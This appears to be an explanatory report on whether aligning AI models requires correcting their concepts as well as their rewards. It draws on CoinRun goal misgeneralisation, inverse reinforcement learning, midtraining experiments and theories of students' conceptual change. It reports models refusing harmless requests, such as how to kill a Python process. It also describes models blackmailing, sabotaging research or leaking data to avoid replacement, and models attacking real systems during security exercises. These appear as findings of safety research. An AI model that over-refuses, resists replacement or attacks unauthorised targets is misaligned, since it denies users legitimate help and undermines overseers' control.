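# Revising an AI system's concepts as well as its rewards: what research on human conceptual change predicts and what model experiments show

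## Concepts, beliefs and rewards in a trained model

A concept is a learned way of grouping cases. People use concepts such as "force" or "harm" to classify things, draw inferences about them and decide what to do, but sometimes the grouping is wrong. A young child who watches someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one will often insist that the tall glass holds more juice. Telling the child the right answer adds a fact about that glass, but the child still lacks a notion of volume, and acquiring one means reorganising an idea the child already has. Psychologists and education researchers call this reorganisation conceptual change, and they have spent decades studying what causes it.

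AI systems can also classify things using a mistaken concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), who use the case of the two glasses, argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. As long as every wolf photograph contains snow, a larger reward for correct labels won't correct that mistake. The overseer (the person or organisation that trains, checks and corrects the system) has to change something other than the size of the reward.

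### How training makes a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model processes text layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it produces, called activations, are computed anew for each input. What the model has learned is therefore in its weights, while its activations reflect how it is processing a particular input.

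Training starts with prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage maximises as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, the x's are the tokens of a text, and the average runs over all the training texts. At each position the procedure checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next, then nudges the weights to raise it. Nobody has to define "harm" at this stage. The model picks up whatever grouping of cases helps it predict how people write about harm.

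Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pre-training objective but uses examples of the behaviour the overseer wants. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as eliciting and formatting abilities more than teaching new ones. If that is right, most of a model's concepts date from pre-training, and later stages work with those concepts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of training on fixed examples. A scoring rule R gives each output a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

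The stages of training differ greatly in size. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the training of an open model with 379 billion weights at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens, and a "mid-training" stage on more carefully curated text added about 1.9 trillion. The team then trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in one domain such as search or tool use, merged them into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 330 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days. The merge took a few minutes because it was arithmetic on the weights.

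An overseer can thus work on the reward, the training text, the weights or the prompt, which is the text the model receives at the moment of use. The prompt is the easiest to change, but its effects are the least durable. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, the smaller GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When the redefinition was removed, the two GPT models went back to the usual meaning on about 98% of items.

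### Errors of fact, concept and reward

Suppose an overseer asks a model to avoid harm. A user describes a wild mushroom, and the model calls it edible when it is poisonous. This is a factual error. The model may understand the concept of harm, and that it includes poisoning, but still be wrong about this species.

A model has a concept error when it draws the boundary of a category in the wrong place. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show a small model that rightly refuses to explain how to blow up a house but also refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar example, "How to kill a python process", which is a routine programming question with an alarming verb. Teaching the model a single fact about balloons or software would not fix the error, because the model groups requests by their wording when it should group them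 by what they would lead to.

In a reward error the model draws the boundary correctly and gives it too little importance, or too much. It classes blackmail as a serious harm and commits blackmail anyway, because the blackmail protects a goal somebody assigned to it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found a way to measure the two parts separately. They asked one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to compare 18 harms in pairs and 14 goals in pairs, and fitted a scale to each set. The harm scale matched the direction of the model's own comparisons for 98% of pairs, and it ran sensibly from short delays up to 100 deaths. Then they set goals against harms in 252 forced choices and modelled the result as

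$$D \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H$$

Here D is how strongly the model leans towards the harmful option, G is the importance of the goal, H is the severity of the harm, and the two β's are the weights on G and H. A scrambled H would be a fault in the concept, while too small a β for harm would be the kind of fault reward is meant to fix. The formula explained about 56% of the variation in choices not used to fit it, against 30% for harm alone and 23% for goals alone. The model's orderly ranking of harms did not make it cautious. In 135 of the 252 conflicts, it almost always chose the harmful option and acted on that choice.

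This result comes from one fairly old model answering terse questions. When the researchers put the same conflicts in a fictional scenario, its choices moved towards refusal. Estimating a separate effect for each goal and harm raised the explained share to 81%, so the two scales leave out a good deal. Still, the separation is real enough to be useful, since a model can rank harms much as a person would and yet act badly.

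Changing the reward addresses a reward error directly. If training keeps penalising blackmail, the model will do it less often, without needing a new concept of blackmail. The overseer can also penalise the balloon refusal, but a score doesn't explain why the refusal was wrong. The weights may shift towards the right boundary for the concept, towards treating balloons as an exception, or towards refusing less of everything. All three can earn the same reward on the cases the overseer scored, so a correct reward can leave the concept wrong. Reward can also change the model's factual beliefs, but only through the outputs that are scored.

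Making a model refuse more or less often is a poor substitute for giving it a better boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models for refusing harmless requests and for complying with harmful ones. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones, but the correlation was close to zero (-0.032). Airavata, a model built for India, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, so its extra caution clearly did not give it a good concept of harm. Qwen-2.5-7B had both figures under 1%. However, 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and differences in general ability could be hiding a trade-off.

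Changing the training text can have a larger effect. Kim and Kim took 256 refusals from a safety dataset and rewrote each in several ways, for instance as a stock apology followed by a reason, or as the reason alone. They fine-tuned copies of the same base models on each version. On one test set of harmless questions that sound alarming, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% after training on an apology plus a reason. It answered 71% after training on reasons alone, and 80% after training on reasons that named the specific danger in the request. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low but rose from 2% to between 4% and 5% with the most specific reasons.

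This result may not mean that the model's concept was repaired. In the same experiments, moving the apology from the start of the response to the end, with the reason unchanged, raised the figure from 39% to 60%. Part of the original fault may have been a habit of opening with "I'm sorry" whenever certain words appeared, which is a shallower problem than a wrong idea of harm.

People may also disagree about where the boundary should be. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness, and their ratings differed in systematic ways that depended partly on their education and their own experience of toxic content. A "wrong" boundary is therefore one that differs from what the overseer intends, and other people may dispute that intention.

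It is hard to tell these errors apart in a live system. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts had described the exercises as simulations, and the company at first thought the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, which would be a fact error. Its researchers then replayed the transcripts with edited evidence to see whether the models acted differently. For one model, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. This suggests too little concern for harm, along with a biased reading of the evidence. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope. That model attacked much less often once the transcript included hints that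 nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic conceded that it had drawn overly strong conclusions about its models' beliefs from what the models said.

### Whether a model has concepts and beliefs

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, which requires no assumptions about minds. "Haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems. A statement such as "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" sorts nothing, so it is a fact rather than a concept. An interpretation of a concept is a function that marks every relevant case as valid or invalid, and one such function is correct. A model has a concept in this sense if its classifications across many cases follow some such function, even if that function is not the correct one.

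The definition of belief is more contested. Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, hold that believing something means having the right dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Interpretationists say a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. Representationalists require more of the system's internal workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews these theories and concludes that, on almost all of them, agents built on language models can have beliefs. In this report, a model believes a claim if it consistently answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true, which is a less demanding standard than any of these theories sets.

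A model may not hold beliefs consistently. It may answer one way in a quiz, another when someone asks for advice, and a third when the prompt invites it to play a part. On this view, it has only a collection of belief-like tendencies, and there is no single belief to correct. Two studies support this view. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes models that judged "a person breathing" plausible but "a dentist breathing" implausible. Giving them the hierarchy of categories did not eliminate such inconsistencies. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 28% of examples (chance would be 50%) and failed about 40% of tasks that asked it to produce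 or edit an example.

Those models are now well behind the most capable ones, and they varied widely even then. When the researchers showed each model its own examples and asked whether they fitted the concept, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found something closer to human competence. On newly written stories about whether someone had broken a rule, people and models both shifted slightly away from the rule's literal wording.

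The working reply to the objection is that consistency is something one can measure, so nobody has to settle it in advance. The simplest measure is the kind of self-check just described, which *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) turns into a rate: how often a model's judgement of an example agrees with the concept it used to produce it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a more demanding test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 prompts to the model. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet. From part of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used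 it to predict the rest through

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $a_j$ is the decision in prompt j, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This is a strict requirement. One number has to do all the work, and a higher z must always make the same decision more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were much worse for weaker models, whose decisions also shifted with the wording. For example, a rule to act when the chance exceeds one third is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one, but weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. These wording effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

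Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a model's beliefs are set by its weights or by the conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Correcting a model in one conversation may therefore not change what it believes in others.

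Measured consistency does not prove belief, because a model that keeps up a role throughout would also look consistent. Smolin and Wilder tested one-off, yes-or-no questions, and they accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, whose standards *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises, require both coherence and use, meaning that the internal state must help produce the output, so that altering it alters behaviour. Tests of belief depth, which measure how far an implanted claim generalises and whether it survives challenge, are based on the same idea.

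### What findings about students can establish

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that a school exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand in the ways people do. The models' high failure rates after giving correct definitions suggest that, at least at that time, they did not.

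Teaching methods, like tests, can't be safely assumed to carry over from people to models. A lesson that changes a student's mind works on someone who has a body, has handled objects and learns words in a particular way. Rane and colleagues cite the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn words as near-empty placeholders and fill them with meaning later, largely by analogy. A language model, by contrast, acquires its concepts by predicting text. Smolin and Wilder, whose results lend some support to describing models as having beliefs, warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people.

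Research on students, including its theories of the different kinds of conceptual change, can suggest hypotheses about models but cannot confirm them. It is a good source of hypotheses because teachers have long dealt with learners who give the right answer but keep the wrong idea. The hypotheses are also unusually easy to test, because a researcher can make two copies of a model, correct each one differently and ask both thousands of questions, which nobody can do with a student. If a method fails such a test on a model, strong evidence that it works in classrooms does not change that result.

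## Why a correct reward can leave a concept wrong

A model in training gets evidence about what its overseer wants from scores, which usually fit more than one explanation. The mathematics is easier to follow in the reverse problem, where a machine watches a person and tries to infer what the person values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* and showed that an observer who is wrong about a person's concepts can also be confidently wrong about their values.

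### Inferring what someone values from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Inferring the reward is appealing because values carry over to new situations. An observer who works out from someone's dinners at home that they dislike spinach can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

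The observer treats the task as a problem of probability. Let ζ be the path the person took, written as a list of situations and the action they chose in each. Let R be a reward function, which states how much each outcome is worth to them. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

Here P(R) is how plausible the observer found R beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is how likely the path would be if the person wanted R. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer imagines a competent planner who wants R and multiplies together the probabilities of that planner's steps:

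$$P(\zeta \mid R) = \prod_{\langle s_t, a_t\rangle \in \zeta} \pi^{\beta}_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The planner's policy π gives a probability for each action a in each situation s, and β controls how much randomness the observer allows for. The transition function T describes what each action leads to. The standard method uses the true T, so it assumes the person understands the world as well as the observer does.

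People often plan with a simplified picture instead, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as T̃. In their example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. So she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food, even though the observer saw her path accurately and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

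How much harm can this do? Suppose one learner infers Alice's rewards using the true T and another infers them using her construal, and each then acts on what it inferred. The gap between what the two learners achieve on the real task has an upper limit:

$$\left|v^{\text{InvCon}} - v^{\text{InvRL}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\left\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\rVert_1$$

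In this formula, |R|^max is the largest reward at stake, and the last factor is the greatest disagreement between the real rules and the person's picture of them. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 times at γ = 0.99, so the possible damage grows quickly as the learner plans further ahead. But this is an upper bound, so we can't infer from it how often errors of that size occur.

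### Inferring concepts and values together

The proposed remedy is to stop treating the person's picture of the world as known. The observer puts both unknowns into one calculation,

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T}) \times P(R, \tilde{T})$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is again a product over the planner's steps, but the imagined planner now uses T̃ in place of T, so each step has the probability $\pi^{\beta}_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t)$.

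Rane and colleagues tried this in small grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks that act as walls. Some squares in the blocks are a lighter blue, and a walker can pass through these "notches". The simulated walkers either knew about notches or didn't, and preferred the pink goal or the yellow one, which makes four types. Each type walked three mazes.

The hard case is a walker who prefers pink and doesn't know about notches. In two of the three mazes, the only route to pink runs through a notch, so this walker goes to yellow in those two and to pink in the third. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, because that preference and ignorance of notches together explain all three paths, while a preference for yellow doesn't explain the trip to pink. When the walker did know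 about notches, the two methods did about equally well.

The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked them to judge, true or false, whether each walker realised they could walk through notches and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. In the hard case 70% did, well above chance, though the other 30% made the same mistake as the standard method. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the standard model's.

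A correlation over four points is weak evidence for choosing between two models. The instructions also told participants that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this kind of explanation once somebody has pointed it out, but not how often they think of it unprompted. The joint method had similar help, because the researchers specified in advance the single feature a walker might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding such features would be hopeless in the real world, where there are countless features to miss.

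In these mazes, the machine has the full map and the person lacks part of it. Training a model usually reverses this, because the overseer knows where a concept's boundary should be and the model has to infer it from scores. In both cases, it is impossible to tell what someone values from their path or their scores without knowing which concepts they were using.

### Two concepts with the same score

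In this invented example, a company trains an assistant to decide which files it may send to outsiders, and awards one point for each correct decision. Of the 200 training files, 80 contain private medical details, and a clerk has stamped all of those "confidential". The other 120 have no medical details and no stamp. An assistant scores 200 points whether it has learned that "confidential" means stamped or that it means the file would expose someone's private life. But if the clerk forgets to stamp a new medical record, the assistant that learned to rely on the stamp sends it out.

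Every score in that training was correct. As with the wolves and the snow, larger rewards would not have helped, nor would another 10,000 files of the same two kinds. Suppose the stamp concept starts three times as likely as the privacy concept, perhaps because a stamp is easier to detect. Both concepts predict the same score on every training file, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at three to one, and the chance of leaking file 201 stays at 75%.

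Adding one unstamped medical record, with the correct score, to the training files makes the privacy concept more likely than the stamp concept. If the learner allows that one score in 20 may be a mistake, the record's score is 19 times as likely under the privacy concept as under the stamp concept (0.95 against 0.05). The odds become 19 to 3 in favour of privacy, and the chance of the stamp concept drops to about 14%. However, a third concept, "stamped, or looks like a medical record", fits the new file and all the old ones. An assistant with that concept would still send out an unstamped letter that names a whistleblower.

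The three-to-one odds stand in for whatever a neural network's design and earlier training make easy to learn. The network doesn't hold a list of concepts and apply Bayes' rule to it.

Rane and colleagues recount a more radical version of this problem, from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in *Concept Alignment*. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached rabbit part, and further pointing will not settle which. An overseer is usually better placed than the linguist, because the right file does distinguish a stamp from a secret, but the overseer has to think of that file.

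### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The best-known demonstration with a trained system is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles competently. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal.

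The study's closer tests showed that the agent hadn't learned one consistent wrong goal, such as "go right", in place of "get the coin". The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. Across 950 images of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

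In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was an error depends on whether the overseer had meant "lines" or "yellow things", and both meanings fit every training maze. The researchers compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

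Later work confirmed the CoinRun result and looked for ways around it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the standard agent being better at staying alive. The same work describes ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. New cases without rewards can therefore help a learner detect that two features no longer occur together, although ACE's designers still had to build in a method for using that information.

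For language models, the scores often come from another learned model, where a concept can also go wrong. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two designs for such a scorer. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of an answer, while an implicit one uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the answer's tokens. In a simplified mathematical setting, both designs correctly rank every pair of answers in the training data. But when the two answers in a pair use tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit model gives them the same score.

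### Training on reasons compared with training on behaviour

CoinRun agents learn about coins only from the game, whereas language models start fine-tuning with many concepts already learned. Even so, the same ambiguous data can teach two language models different values, depending on their earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

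Li and colleagues call the extra stage model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Before any fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, the model is trained on generated texts that discuss the spec. The method is similar to synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the generated documents treat a chosen claim as true.

They also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, without midtraining, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. The midtraining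 documents added 41 million tokens of training, so part of the advantage might come from the amount of data, though fine-tuning on conversations alone needed 10 to 60 times as much data to match the combined method.

Anthropic has compared training on actions with training on reasons more directly. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests where the models faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The rate started at 22% and fell only to 15% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. They then generated new responses using extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to weigh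 one's uncertainty about what is right, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in these transcripts too, but discussed the ethics of its choice more often. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried picking transcripts by their score from the preference model, the learned scorer that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This worked even less well than picking them by whether the assistant had resisted temptation. They think the preference model itself represented good behaviour poorly in these situations. If so, the reward was wrong too, and more training on it would have strengthened the mistake.

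In their most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, with no temptations for the AI. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the transcripts with ethical reasoning. The dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader set of alignment tests.

These results fit the idea that explanations correct a concept that examples leave unchanged, but they don't isolate explanation as the cause. The extra instructions were to be honest and defer to human decisions, so they may have changed the assistant's character in the transcripts as well as its reasoning. In the advice dataset, Claude finally rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a model spec. Without that step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the advice alone did little, and the rewriting improved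 several things at once. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work.

In the same report, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The comparison model was not trained on this material, so the result shows that the material helps, but not that it works better than demonstrations. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness.

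### A stress test of the explanations

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can follow a charter, whose rules favour crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favoured. In later assignments where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. An equivalent model trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

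So far this agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with cases where the charter and the price disagreed and the right answer was the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time. But it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an overseer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

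The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of training. In a different model, Gemma-4-26B, they raised charter-following by 34% when the model was then trained on the ambiguous assignments with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

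Anthropic's finding that the benefit survives reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents had taught, while the clerk's rewards fit thrift equally well. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and their charter's rules are rather arbitrary, so understanding "fewest runs this year goes first" helps a model less than understanding why blackmail is wrong. They add that they copied public methods and that developers probably have better ones.

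Some evidence also comes from inside a developer. Baines and colleagues report that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training, and that midtraining brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

OpenAI's stated aims have nevertheless moved towards teaching values. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) argues that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods for this purpose and will share results later. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model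 Spec.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. As with the stamped files, if several readings of a value lead to the same answer, the example gives a model no reason to learn the intended reading.

### Whether more varied rewards would be enough

One could object that all these failures come from training data with too little variety, and that an overseer who rewarded a wide enough range of cases would teach the right concept without explaining anything. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) lists lack of training diversity as one possible cause, and the experiments give the objection considerable support. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly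 improved the agent's behaviour. The variation need not cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

Language models give similar results. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on up to 80,000 examples with written-out reasoning eventually did as well as adding the documents, with harmful actions close to zero in both cases. They also tested two ways of expanding a short list of rules, and found that adding more detailed subrules and explaining the values behind the rules both helped. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced the rate of this fault from 20% to 2%, while subrules reduced it to 12%.

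But the kind of variety matters more than the amount. CoinRun's levels already varied endlessly in layout, which didn't help while the coin was always at the end. In a maze version, where cheese always appeared in or near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make the area where it could appear quite large before the agent stopped relying on location. Kutasov and colleagues varied their reinforcement learning tasks by adding tools and more complex instructions, without changing the users' requests. They call the resulting drop in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction, and small but significant in their results section.

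The 2% results in CoinRun and the trading world both show that a few cases that separate two concepts can outweigh a much larger amount of training that doesn't, whether those cases push the model towards the overseer's concept or away from it. Varying the rewards is therefore an effective fix that needs few cases when an overseer already suspects that the model has confused coins with the ends of levels. It helps much less against a confusion that nobody has thought of, because nobody will have written the case that exposes it.

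Explanations could in principle teach a model to handle those cases, but so far they have only partly done so. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed five of the charter's seven clauses but did not cover the other two. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed the missing clauses 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the figures were 26% and 37%. Both models learned the other five clauses fully from examples alone. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, the models read documents about eight new rules and then saw examples of four. They used the other four less as fine-tuning went on.

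## Theories of how people's concepts change

Physics students can get good marks without acquiring the right concept. *Theorizing Concept Learning in Physics Education Research* (Amin, Levin and Levrini, 2022) recounts how the physicist Eric Mazur came to call the apparent success of university courses "a complete illusion". Students could recite Newton's third law, under which two colliding bodies push on each other equally hard, and could use it in calculations. But when they considered a heavy truck hitting a light car, many were convinced that the truck exerted the larger force.

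According to physicists, the only force on a ball thrown upward, once it has left the hand, is gravity (ignoring the air), which slows the ball to a stop and then pulls it down. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) explains that many students describe two forces instead. They think the hand gives the ball an upward force, which gradually dies away until gravity takes over. These students had a concept of force before any lesson, and theories of conceptual change disagree about what has to happen to it.

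### Posner's four conditions

Posner, Strike and colleagues, in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), took their theory from the philosophy of science. Scientists mostly solve problems within assumptions they don't question, but occasionally they replace the assumptions themselves, which the historian Thomas Kuhn called a scientific revolution. On this account, students likewise usually fit a new phenomenon into the concepts they have. Sometimes they must replace or reorganise a central concept, which they normally do only when four conditions hold.

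The learner must be dissatisfied with the old concept, having met enough unsolved puzzles to lose faith in it. The new concept must be intelligible, so that the learner can work out what the world would be like if it were right. It must also be plausible, meaning that it seems able to solve the puzzles and fits with the learner's other knowledge. Physicists before the twentieth century resisted geologists' claims about the age of the world because they knew of nothing that could have kept the sun burning for so long. Finally, the new concept must be fruitful, meaning that it opens up new areas of inquiry.

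Posner and colleagues illustrated these conditions with interviews about Einstein's special theory of relativity. They asked students who had finished a unit on it, and several instructors, to solve two problems about clocks while thinking aloud. One student read a derivation showing that two clocks would disagree but still held that time runs at the same rate everywhere. She explained away the result by comparing time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets zero. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods look shorter but insisted that they don't really shrink. Both had learned Einstein's results without giving up the older ideas of time and length.

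A student can understand each of the two postulates of Einstein's theory fairly easily, but imagining a world in which both are true is hard. The student can therefore apply the formulas correctly without revising their concept of time, and a teacher may mistake this for understanding. Posner and colleagues expected real change to be slow, with "many false starts and mistakes". They also thought that an anomaly by itself would rarely cause dissatisfaction with the old concept, because the learner has to see why the two conflict and care about removing the conflict.

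The interviews illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the researchers did not compare learners who met the four conditions with learners who didn't.

### The criticism that the account was too rational

Posner and colleagues describe learning as "a rational activity". They acknowledge that motivation and feelings may affect whether learning happens, and that giving up basic assumptions can be "potentially threatening", but they include neither motivation nor emotion in their four conditions for conceptual change. Critics argue that a student could find Einstein's theory intelligible and plausible and still lack the interest or confidence to work through it.

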